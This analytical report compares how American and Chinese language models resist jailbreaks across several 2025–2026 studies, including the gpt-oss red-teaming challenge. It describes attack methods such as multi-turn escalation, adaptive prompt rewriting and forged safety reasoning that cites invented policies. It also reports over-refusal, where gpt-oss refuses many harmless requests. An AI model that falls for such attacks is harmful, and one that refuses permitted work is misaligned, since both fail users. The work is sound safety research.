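Gemma is the strongest example for Cisco's explanation, but its single-turn results don't suggest unusually careful safety training. Single-turn attacks succeeded against it 15.33% of the time, which was worse than the average. When attacks manipulated the context of a request, Gemma failed 33.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for Qwen3. Its success rate for attackers rose only slightly in the multi-turn test partly because it was already fairly high in the single-turn one.

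Size could instead explain Gemma's multi-turn score, but Chang and colleagues leave the effect of size to future research. Cisco's later results on size are mixed. Among OpenAI's closed models, about 25% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with about 12% against each of the smaller Mini and Nano versions. Among OpenAI's open models, the larger one was more resistant. Neither comparison includes a model known to be as small as Gemma 3 1B.

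Cisco's 2026 retest of gpt-oss-20b, published in *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models*, is a more serious problem for the explanation.

| Model and test | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, November 2025 | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 2026 | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 2026 | 7.24% | 61.22% |

The smaller model's single-turn and multi-turn rates had both at least doubled. Its multi-turn rate was now 65 points higher than its single-turn rate, a larger gap than DeepSeek's in the first test. OpenAI had trained the model before either test, so the change must have come from Cisco's test rather than OpenAI's priorities.

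The way Cisco counted successes may explain part of the increase. The multi-turn rates in the retest all match whole-number counts out of 98, which is close to the 96 aims. Cisco may therefore have counted an aim as achieved if any of the five strategies worked, instead of scoring each strategy separately. That would raise the rate even if the model behaved the same. It would not explain why the single-turn rate also more than doubled, so the prompts or the scoring probably changed too.

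The American multi-turn average depends heavily on one result. Replacing 39.66% with the retest's 79.59% would raise it from 52% to 62%. That would not be a fair new average, because the other six models were not retested and their rates might also have risen. But the original 20-point gap looks less solid now that a second test by the same company has roughly doubled one of the scores behind it.

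### The range among closed American models

In May 2026, Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a similar study of 15 closed models, all from American companies. It reports results for 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. It counts one xAI model twice, with its reasoning mode on and off.

| Company | Entries | Lowest multi-turn success rate | Highest multi-turn success rate |
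|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 | 7.89% (Nova 2 Lite) | 30.85% (Nova Micro) |
| Anthropic | 5 | 11.16% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 16.20% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| OpenAI | 4 | 12.18% (GPT-5.4 Mini) | 24.68% (GPT-5.4) |
| xAI | 2 | 43.47% (Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on) | 88.30% (Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off) |
| Google | 1 | 73.35% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 73.35% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Attack success rates for American closed models therefore ranged over 80 points. Most of the models were fairly resistant, with a median rate of 16%, but more than 70% of the attacks succeeded against two entries. It is evidently hard to predict how a closed model will behave in a long conversation just from knowing that it is American.

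Comparing these rates with the 2025 ones can't show how much safer closed models are, because Cisco had changed its test. Conley and Chang also accessed the closed models through their providers' services, so some of the variation could come from the provider filters that Sambamoorthy and colleagues mention.

Google's result fits badly with Cisco's earlier explanation, in which Google was the leading example of a developer that put safety first. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest increase in the new study, from 18% for single prompts to 73% for conversations. A company's general attitude to safety can't predict much if its models behave this differently, although Gemini and Gemma are different products and faced different tests.

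Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts against all three Amazon models, which is a reason to doubt the measure. Nova Lite, for instance, failed about 64% of the single-turn prompts but only 29% of the multi-turn attacks. An attacker who can continue a conversation has at least as many chances as one who must stop after the first message, so a comparison using the same requests and opening messages should not produce this result. Cisco used different sets of prompts for the two parts, so the difference between the two rates depends partly on how hard each set was for a particular model and may not isolate the effect of a longer conversation.

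Cisco's account of the cause had also changed by May. In a blog post about the closed-model study, it called weakness in multi-turn conversations "a structural property of the current frontier" and denied that it resulted from open-weight alignment choices or from prioritising capability. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that Conley and Chang still found larger increases among companies that publicly emphasised their models' power. Both could be true if every model is vulnerable and a developer's priorities affect only the degree. Public statements are a weak test of this, because marketing may have little to do with how much work a company put into refusals.

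The two Grok entries come from the same developer, but the multi-turn rate was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), no public benchmark or model card reviewed for the study had captured this effect.

The 45-point swing is more than twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages in the 2025 test. Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5-Air can also run with reasoning on or off, but Cisco's 2025 table gives only one score for each. Reasoning might affect those models much less, or even in the opposite direction, but a fair comparison between countries would still require testing them in both modes.

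## Google's Gemma under different tests

Google's Gemma 3 1B had the lowest attack success rate of the eight models in Cisco's multi-turn test, at about 26%. Three months later, in February 2026, *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues) reported that it was the most vulnerable of six small models. In that study, 67% of the jailbreak prompts worked on it, compared with 1.37% on a DeepSeek model of about the same size.

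### The small-model study

Jaiswal and colleagues collected 73 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, public datasets and research papers, and wrote some variants. They sent the same prompts to all six models. A language model labelled each answer as vulnerable or not, and people checked a sample of the labels. An answer that helped with only part of a harmful request still counted as vulnerable.

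The team counted empty answers as safe, although it also called them a different kind of failure. Prompts that timed out stayed in the total of 73, so a timeout lowered a model's failure rate as much as a refusal did. The table also gives the failure rate among finished answers only. The last column comes from a separate test of ten models with 94 prompt-injection prompts, which try to make a model ignore its earlier instructions.

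| Model | Harmful answers | Safe answers | Timeouts | Failure rate, all 73 prompts | Failure rate, finished answers | Failure rate, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 49 | 4 | 20 | 67% | 92% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36 | 16 | 20 | 49% | 69% | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8 | 47 | 18 | 11% | 15% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 35 | 31 | 10% | 17% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 1 | 54 | 18 | 1% | 2% | 34% |
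| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0% | none finished | 0% |

Timeouts don't explain Gemma's poor result, since leaving them out makes it look worse. They matter more for Qwen3 4B, which finished no answers. Twelve of its prompts timed out, and the published table doesn't account for the other 61. Its count of harmful answers is zero, as it would be for a model that refused every prompt.

DeepSeek's near-perfect score is also hard to interpret. The yes-or-no label does not distinguish a refusal from a rambling, useless answer, and the paper does not count refusals separately. The model tested is a far smaller one that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, not the R1 that Cisco jailbroke 50 times out of 50.

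The models ranked differently on the prompt-injection test, although its prompts included role-playing jailbreaks and were not very different in kind from those in the jailbreak test. Qwen3 1.7B, which had resisted most of the jailbreaks, did worst of all ten models on prompt injection, and DeepSeek's failure rate rose to 34%. Gemma 3 1B did badly on both tests.

Success also depended heavily on the source of the prompts. Half of the attempts with prompts from one collection succeeded, but none did with prompts from one Reddit forum. A different mix of sources could therefore have changed every model's score.

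This may partly explain why Cisco's results for Gemma were so different. Conversation length can't be the whole explanation, because Cisco's single-turn attacks succeeded against Gemma only 15% of the time. The two teams also used different judges, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

### When a model cannot give a harmful answer

A jailbreak can fail because the model refuses, or because the model tries to help but writes something useless. Most attack success rates combine the two:

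attack success rate = share of attacks that get past refusal × share of those answers that are harmful

A model that refuses 70 of 100 attacks and gives detailed harmful answers to the other 30 has an attack success rate of 30%. A model that refuses none of them has the same rate if only 30 of its answers are good enough to count as harmful.

The reason for failure may not matter much to someone who wants to misuse that particular model, since a useless answer is no help, but it matters a lot for judging the developer. Incapacity disappears as models grow, so a tiny model's low score is weak evidence about a larger one from the same company. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a defence can score as robust by always producing safe-looking but uninformative text.

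This explanation seems most likely to fit Gemma 3 1B, but the small-model study is evidence against its simplest version, that the model can't write harmful text. The model gave 49 answers that the judge considered harmful, so it can evidently write such text in response to a single prompt. It might still have lost track of Cisco's longer conversations. Cisco could settle this by publishing how many of its failed attacks ended in a refusal and how many in confusion.

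### LJ-Bench's check on Gemma 2B

*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 630 questions about 76 types of crime, based on Californian law and the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored each answer from 1 (no useful help) to 5 (detailed help that could cause significant harm). The smallest of the 16 models tested was a two-billion-parameter Gemma. The paper calls it Gemma-2B but cites Google's report on Gemma 2, so it could belong to either of the first two generations.

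The table gives the average harm scores of three models and the share of Gemma's answers that scored 1, which Tseng and colleagues call its refusal rate.

| Type of prompt | Gemma 2B refusal rate | Gemma 2B score | Qwen2 72B score | Llama 3.1 8B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no attack | 92.4% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Demand for a cheerful, compliant opening | 72.7% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
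| Role-play | 91.9% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Instruction to drop all ethical limits | 83.6% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Well-known public persona jailbreak | 86.7% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Simple rewording of the question | 62.9% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Gemma resisted every attack better than the much larger Qwen model. Llama 3.1 8B was nearly as resistant as Gemma to some attacks but had almost no resistance to another.

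The team checked whether Gemma scored low only because it was incapable of giving harmful answers. They cited its high refusal rates and examined answers that got through, which they judged to be as specific as those of larger models. They published one example, about insurance fraud. The refusal rate is weak evidence that Gemma was capable, because the scoring rules give a 1 both to refusals and to answers that are irrelevant or useless to an attacker, so a model that wrote nonsense would also appear to refuse.

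Under the rewording attack, 62.9% of Gemma's answers scored 1 and the overall average was 1.5, so the rest averaged roughly 2.3. A 2 means the answer gives minor information without the details needed to do harm, so many of the answers that got past Gemma's refusals this way were not very dangerous. The same rough calculation gives an average above 4 for answers to plain questions that got through, which means Gemma could write detailed harmful answers to at least some questions.

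In an adaptive attack, where a second language model kept rewriting the prompt, Gemma's average harm score rose to nearly 4.5 out of 5. A model incapable of harmful answers could not have scored that high, so Gemma's refusals probably accounted for much of its success against the fixed prompts. Those refusals gave little protection once the attacker adapted. Oddly, a related attack that explores several rewrites at once barely raised Gemma's scores. A newer Gemini model judged both adaptive attacks, so the results are not strictly comparable with the table. The team did not run either attack on Qwen, so it is unclear whether Gemma would have kept its lead.

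### Larger models, from Gemma 1 to Gemma 4

In tests of larger Gemma models, a model's inability to answer affects the results less. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested one model from each of the four generations. A program started from HarmBench's requests and repeatedly altered and combined attacks, keeping the best one it found for each mix of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The attack success rate is the share of these kept attacks that produced a harmful answer. Because the program had discarded weaker attacks, the rate isn't comparable with Cisco's.

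| Model | Plain requests that succeeded | Evolved attacks that succeeded | Evolved attacks that avoided a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3, which did well in Cisco's multi-turn test, was the weakest generation in this one. Mitra suggests that adding image input may have disrupted its safety training, but notes that changes in the training data or method could also explain the result. Gemma 4, which also accepts images, did best.

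The last column shows how much the results depend on the definition of success. The first version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which would put Gemma 3 at 69%. The current version also requires the answer to be harmful, which lowers the figure to 34%. The gap isn't an exact measure of how often the model was unable to give a harmful answer, because some harmless answers may have been deliberate.

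Gemma 4's improvement was uneven. No attacks succeeded in the chemical and biological category, and only 2% did in cybercrime, compared with 83% for Gemma 3. But 53% of misinformation attacks still worked. Gemma 4 looks far safer than Gemma 3 for a government worried about weapons and hacking, but the improvement might matter less to an election authority.

These results are tentative. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few for any difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard, although Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. The judge was a small Llama model, and a larger one agreed with only 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels it rechecked. The Gemma 4 model was also more than twice the size of the Gemma 3 model, so size may explain part of the improvement. Lack of capability is unlikely to explain the differences, though, since the largest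 and newest model had the lowest score.

### Google's claims and the missing comparison with Qwen

Google also reported that Gemma 4 had better content safety than earlier Gemma models, according to *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026). This is consistent with the direction of Mitra's results. But better content safety doesn't necessarily mean better jailbreak resistance, because a model can refuse a direct request and still comply when an attacker disguises it.

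The industry consortium MLCommons measures that difference. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, first with plain harmful requests and then with single-turn jailbreaks built from the same requests. They report a resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Across the eight models, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of about 7.6 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smallest models, which all have 31 billion parameters or fewer. All the Gemma models in the other tests are in that size range, though three models are too few to show that size caused the larger gap. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one.

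A negative gap means that a model answers unsafely less often under attack than it normally does, but it doesn't show how often. A model that answers unsafely 20% of the time normally and 18% under attack has a negative gap, yet it is more dangerous than one that goes from 1% to 5%. Maple and colleagues also list several possible causes of a negative gap besides robustness. A model might fail to understand the disguised request, which is again incapacity, or it might refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. The judges could also have made mistakes. The team recommends reading safety scores together with capability scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

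These results don't show whether Gemma is harder to jailbreak than a Qwen model of similar size. The small-model study ran its prompt-injection test on a matched pair, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, and neither failed on any of the 94 prompts. That tie means little, because Qwen3 4B finished no answers in the jailbreak test. The team left Gemma 3 4B out of that test after preliminary trials in which some models kept timing out or returning nothing. Xu and colleagues tried jailbreaks written for other models on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B, but their table averages the results for these two models and a small Llama model.

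There seems to be no independent test with published success rates for the same jailbreak prompts on both Gemma 4 and a Qwen model of similar size. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* compares Gemma 4 12B with Qwen3.5 9B, but its attack involves retraining the model to plant a hidden trigger, which is a different threat from jailbreak prompts.

Alibaba's recent models may well be strong competition for Gemma in jailbreak resistance. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests on which higher scores are better, four Qwen3.5 models with between 4 and 122 billion parameters scored from 98.6 to 99.2 out of 100 for jailbreak robustness. Claude 4.5, the best closed model in that comparison, scored 98.5. These scores and Gemma 4's 12.3% attack success rate in Mitra's study don't show which model is safer, because Mitra counted only the best attacks from a long search.

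## OpenAI's gpt-oss under independent testing

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, in August 2025. In a May 2026 comparison, both resisted jailbreaks better on average than a Llama model and a Qwen model. The difference was largest with jailbreaks already in circulation. A stronger automated attack succeeded on at least 90% of requests against each of the four models. The gpt-oss models also refuse many harmless requests, which probably accounts for some of their resistance.

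### How OpenAI trained the models to refuse

Ordinary refusal training shows a model examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, also teaches the reasoning that leads to the decision. Reflection used the same approach for its Beam model, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Reflection gave a model its written safety policy together with a request, and had the model produce several answers, each with its reasoning.
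2. A second model discarded the answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.
3. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it read as general thinking about safety, without reciting the policy.
4. Reflection then trained on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model had to learn the principles well enough to apply them from memory.

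OpenAI's version may differ in detail. The hope is that a model will be harder to fool with rewording if it considers what a request would achieve.

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to give the system message priority over the developer's instructions, and those priority over the user's. This training was less successful. In a test where the user tried to make the model break a rule in the system message, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the rule 64% of the time and the larger one 78%, compared with 92% for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI says developers may be less able to prevent jailbreaks of gpt-oss by writing a careful system message. The order of priority offers no protection against someone who downloads the model to misuse it, because whoever runs the model can write the system message.

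### The model card's jailbreak scores

In its own jailbreak test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests from its existing safety tests. Automated graders then checked the answers against OpenAI's policies. The score is the share of answers that the graders did not consider unsafe, so higher is better.

| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
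| Violence | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Sexual content | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.974 |

Subtracting a score from 1 gives the attack success rate. The smaller model scored 0.960 to 0.982, so between 2% and 4% of its answers were unsafe.

OpenAI calls the test StrongReject, after the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, but OpenAI used its own requests and graders, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The jailbreaks were already known, and OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss against some of them. The table is therefore better evidence about known attacks than about new ones, and it includes no Chinese model.

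Both gpt-oss models did worse on a harder test in the same model card, which OpenAI built from long conversations that resemble real use. On requests about non-violent crime, the smaller model scored 0.656 and the larger one 0.692, so 31 to 34 percent of their answers were unsafe. The closed o4-mini did about as badly, at 0.658. In both of Cisco's tests, gpt-oss-20b was also much weaker in conversations than against single prompts.

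### XLab's fifteen hours

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, from the University of Chicago's XLab AI Security Team, spent about 15 hours trying to jailbreak gpt-oss-20b. They judged it "exceptionally robust to black-box jailbreaks", meaning attacks in which the attacker can only send text and read the replies. The team did not run the same attacks on other models or compare its own attack with published ones, so "exceptionally" reflects the opinion of experienced testers rather than a measured lead over Llama or Qwen.

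The team still jailbroke the model by targeting its step-by-step reasoning, the part that deliberative alignment had trained. The four researchers wrote prompts by hand and retried until they got past the refusals on every request they attempted. They then automated the attack and ran it on requests from HarmBench, each reworded in eight ways. With several retries on different wordings, it succeeded about 85% of the time.

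These results fit the team's description of the model as "robust" if the word means that finding a working jailbreak takes time and skill. They support it less well if the word means that the model can resist a determined attacker. The team did not consider its attack to be among the strongest available. It expected simple filters on incoming prompts to stop the attack in a commercial product, but a downloaded copy comes without those filters.

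The 85% figure depends on a fairly loose definition of success. Roe and colleagues counted any answer with non-trivial harmful information, even if it included disclaimers. They thought requiring detailed information without caveats would give a much lower rate. But their automated judge sometimes mistook harmful answers with disclaimers for safe ones, so it probably missed some successes under their own definition.

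The model's written reasoning gives some idea of how its refusals work and fail. When the model refused, it usually restated the request, decided it was not allowed and confirmed the refusal. In one set of attacks, the reasoning mentioned a policy in about 75% of refusals but only about 30% of the cases where the model complied. Sometimes the model invented a policy that permitted the request. It could also refuse one wording of a question and answer another, even though its reasoning about the first had correctly identified the malicious purpose.

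Deliberative alignment therefore seems to work best when the model recalls its rules, and a jailbreak can block or corrupt that recall. The visible reasoning also helps attackers because it shows what the model checks before it answers or refuses. The team used it to guide the design of the attack.

Some protection remained even when the model failed to refuse. Successful attacks often produced short answers, and the model's reasoning sometimes included plans to add safety warnings. Sexual content tended to turn into nonsense, which the team attributed to OpenAI's filtering of the training data. But many other answers were structured and detailed. Four people working for 15 hours could explore only a small part of what might go wrong. Many more people later tested the same model in a public challenge.

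### Four models under the same attacks

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin et al., 2026) provides the direct comparison that the model card and the XLab test lack. Researchers from the University of Murcia and IBM tested both gpt-oss models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They used 50 HarmBench requests, chosen to represent a set of 278 on chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, other illegal activities, misinformation and harassment.

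The team tried each request in five ways: plainly, in disguised text, with known human-written jailbreaks, with an established multi-turn attack and with a new automated attack of its own. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 5, and the team counted a 4 or 5 as a success. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could carry out with a little more research.

The second column below is the average the team published. The third is the average without the new attack, which was much stronger than the others. The last three show how often the new attack had succeeded after 10, 50 and 100 attempts per request.

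| Model | Average, all five methods | Average without the new attack | New attack, 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 53% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.8% | 32% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.5% | 24% | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.2% | 17% | 40% | 74% | 90% |

Both gpt-oss models resisted jailbreaks better than Llama and Qwen did. The smaller one has less than a third of Llama's parameters, so size alone cannot explain the ranking. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that safety training matters more than size across model families, though the larger gpt-oss model was more resistant than the smaller one.

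The averages don't show how much the gap depends on the attack. The next table compares the most and least resistant models. Qwen's figure for the multi-turn attack is calculated from its published average and its other results.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3 8B | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 33% | 33 |
| Known human-written jailbreaks | 8% | 100% | 92 |
| Established multi-turn attack | 56% | 78% | 22 |
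| New automated attack, up to 100 attempts | 90% | 100% | 10 |

Known jailbreaks worked on all 50 requests to Qwen but on only four of the 50 to gpt-oss-120b, a large difference for someone who copies a prompt from the internet. With the strongest attack, however, the two models differed on only five requests.

The team replayed successful prompts from the new attack, unchanged, on models other than the ones they were developed against. On gpt-oss-120b, prompts developed against Qwen worked only 2% of the time, and those developed against Llama worked 6% of the time. But the same method succeeded 90% of the time when it could adapt to gpt-oss-120b directly. OpenAI's training seems to have been good at stopping attacks made for other models, but much less good at stopping an attacker who learns from gpt-oss's own answers.

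After ten attempts, the strong attack had succeeded on 40% of requests to gpt-oss-120b, compared with 96% for Llama and 100% for Qwen. More attempts closed most of the gap. A limit on attempts would therefore preserve much of gpt-oss-120b's advantage, but a downloaded copy has no such limit.

The smaller gpt-oss model's advantage is also less certain than the averages suggest. If only the top score of 5 counts as success, the new attack worked on 48% of requests to gpt-oss-20b within ten attempts, compared with 36% for Llama. After 100 attempts, both models were at 90%. Llama more often gave nearly complete answers, while gpt-oss-20b gave fully detailed ones after fewer attempts.

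The main weakness of the comparison is the choice of Chinese model. Qwen3 8B is the smallest of the four, and by May 2026 it was about a year old. It cannot represent DeepSeek, Kimi or the larger Qwen models. Two of the tested models also helped run the test. The larger gpt-oss model graded the answers, including its own, while Qwen3 8B helped write the new attack's prompts and screened out obvious refusals. The team did not have people check the grades. Bias in the judge might shift some percentages, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 92 points.

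The American advantage under known jailbreaks disappears in the MLCommons benchmark, in which Maple and colleagues included larger and newer Chinese models. Under attack, gpt-oss-120b's share of safe answers fell by 3.3 points, while the shares for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 rose. These changes suggest that Qwen3 8B's collapse under familiar jailbreaks is a poor guide to the current Chinese flagships, though they don't show which model was safest overall.

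Closed American models varied widely too. The Murcia and IBM team took 40 prompts that had worked fully on gpt-oss-120b and replayed them unchanged on other models. The prompts succeeded 70% of the time on both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

### The price in over-refusal

According to Roe and colleagues, some users of open models complained that gpt-oss was too cautious to be useful. Three sets of measurements support the complaint but lead to different conclusions about how much it matters.

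*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,319 prompts from a benchmark of requests that look harmful but are supposed to be harmless. The benchmark's makers had picked prompts that several strong models refused, so high refusal rates were likely. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) used 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote when asked for realistic queries that a model might treat as unsafe. Reflection AI measured refusals on messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

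| Test | gpt-oss | Chinese models | Other American open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | 69.8% (20b) | 29.4% (Qwen3 30B), 29.4% (DeepSeek V3.1) | 44.1% (Gemma 3 1B) |
| Military questions | 97.0% (20b), 96.7% (120b) | 73.5% (Kimi K2 Thinking), 64.6% (Qwen3 32B), 25.8% (DeepSeek R1) | 48.9% (Gemma 3 27B), 42.7% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Ordinary messages | 4.3% (120b) | 2.4% (Kimi K3), 1.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | |

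The gpt-oss models refused most often in every row. On the first test, the 20b model refused more than twice as often as the Chinese models. Zhou and colleagues found that some prompts in the benchmark were actually harmful, including one about disguising illicit funds, so not all of those refusals were mistakes. They also generated new prompts for each model and used two other models to filter out harmful ones. gpt-oss-20b refused 77% of the new prompts developed from the same benchmark, while Qwen and DeepSeek each refused 38%. Mislabelled prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

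The military test is harder to interpret. A downloaded model cannot tell whether a question about explosives or terrorist tactics comes from a soldier or an anonymous member of the public, so refusing may be sensible as a general rule even when it is wrong for the army. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, so they have a commercial reason to show that general models refuse too much. Still, a model that refuses 97% of such questions is almost useless for military work without changes.

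Ordinary users would notice the problem much less. gpt-oss-120b refused about one in 23 of the WildChat messages, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about one in 59. Some of those refusals may have been justified, since real users sometimes ask for harmful things. Reflection competes with OpenAI, but the rates in its report are too low to make gpt-oss look unusable. OpenAI's caution mainly affects people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous, such as security researchers.

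Like Llama 2, gpt-oss may resist some jailbreaks simply because it refuses more requests that look risky, including harmless ones. If so, OpenAI deserves less credit for that resistance. Earlier tests of 25 models, which Zhou and colleagues cite, found a strong correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Reflection AI saw the same trade-off during one stage of Beam's reinforcement learning, when refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%.

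The trade-off can vary with model size. When Reflection applied the same safety training to a model five times larger, over-refusals fell by almost half and performance on harmful requests dropped by only about 3%. A bigger model may be better at distinguishing a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. But gpt-oss-120b refused the military questions at almost the same rate as the 20b model.

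A fairer comparison would pair gpt-oss with a Chinese model that refuses a similar share of harmless requests. If Alibaba made Qwen as cautious as gpt-oss, known jailbreaks would probably succeed against it less often, though nobody has shown by how much. Not all American models are this cautious. On the military questions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B refused less often than the Chinese models Qwen3 32B and Kimi K2 Thinking.

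## The public red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss-20b

On 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI invited the public to attack the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. It offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, for previously unreported weaknesses. More than 600 teams entered, and they found several new ways past the model's refusals. Their entries prove that these weaknesses exist, but they don't show how often the model fails or whether a Chinese model would fail more often.

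### Rules and scoring

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. According to a copy of the contest rules, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, teams had until 26 August to submit up to five findings each. Every finding had to include the prompts, the model's outputs and a way to reproduce the result. Teams could examine the model's internal workings, but they could not retrain it or alter its weights.

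The rules listed nine topics of interest, including deception, sabotage, leaking data, unsafe tool use and behaving differently when tested. Most of these concern a model that misleads or harms the person using it. Most jailbreak tests measure whether a model can be made to help with a crime, which fell within the contest's general scope but was not one of the nine topics.

Three of the seven judges came from OpenAI. The other four were the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and one judge each from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. They scored each finding from 0 to 10 for severity, the number of people it could affect, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. They also graded each team's report for clarity and could give credit for useful code.

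Only the first two of the five scores, severity and breadth, measure how dangerous a weakness is. If the judges weighted all five equally, a clever, well-documented finding that scored 1 on both and 10 on the other three would get 32 points. A catastrophic weakness that could affect billions of people would get 29 if it scored 10 on both and 3 on the other three. These rules suit a research prize, but the winners did not necessarily find the model's most dangerous faults.

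### Entrants and winners

Published figures for the contest's size differ, mainly because they count different things. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a machine-learning centre in Munich, gives over 5,900 participants and more than 600 submissions. Holistic AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, and Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* also report more than 600 submissions. The copy of the rules shows 5,555 entrants but only 207 submissions, probably because it dates from before the deadline.

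More than 600 teams submitted one report each. Many of the 5,900 participants probably signed up without submitting anything. At five findings per team, 600 reports could have contained up to 3,000 findings.

OpenAI offered ten prizes of $50,000. Holistic AI and University College London jointly won one for work on agents. Durner, an individual entrant, received an honourable mention. A team led by Shuo Chen in Munich placed in the top 20, which seems to have combined the ten winners with ten honourable mentions. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui presumably received a prize or an honourable mention, because they presented their entry at the closing workshop in October, where the speakers came from the winning and commended teams. A team from Northeastern University also published a detailed entry, but its placing is unclear.

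### False policies and confused instructions

Ye and Cui found that gpt-oss-20b could treat an attacker's text as its own reasoning. The model often complied when a message imitated its reasoning about safety rules and cited an invented rule that allowed the request.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) later tested this attack on six OpenAI models using the StrongREJECT questions. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against both gpt-oss models and the closed o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time against three versions of GPT-5. Plain requests and ordinary jailbreaks succeeded only 0–4% of the time, though the jailbreak figures came from OpenAI's own tests and are not strictly comparable.

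Absurd invented rules worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When the team reworded the argument so that it no longer sounded like the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Success seems to have depended mostly on the style of the text and little on its content.

A second weakness was that the model did not reliably follow the order of priority OpenAI had taught it for system, developer and user messages, as Durner reports in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Ye and colleagues help to explain this by arguing that models often judge who is speaking by how a text sounds, even when it is labelled as coming from someone else. An attacker can therefore gain the authority of a more trusted speaker by writing like one.

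*Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the Northeastern entry, reports a related problem with conflicting rules. When a prompt mixed a rule that forbade an answer with one that permitted it, the model might follow either. Attacks that exploited this conflict succeeded 44.4% of the time, compared with 20% for rewording the request and 3.3% for asking plainly. The attacks needed no special access to the model, so an ordinary chatbot user could have tried them.

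### Suspected tests and agents

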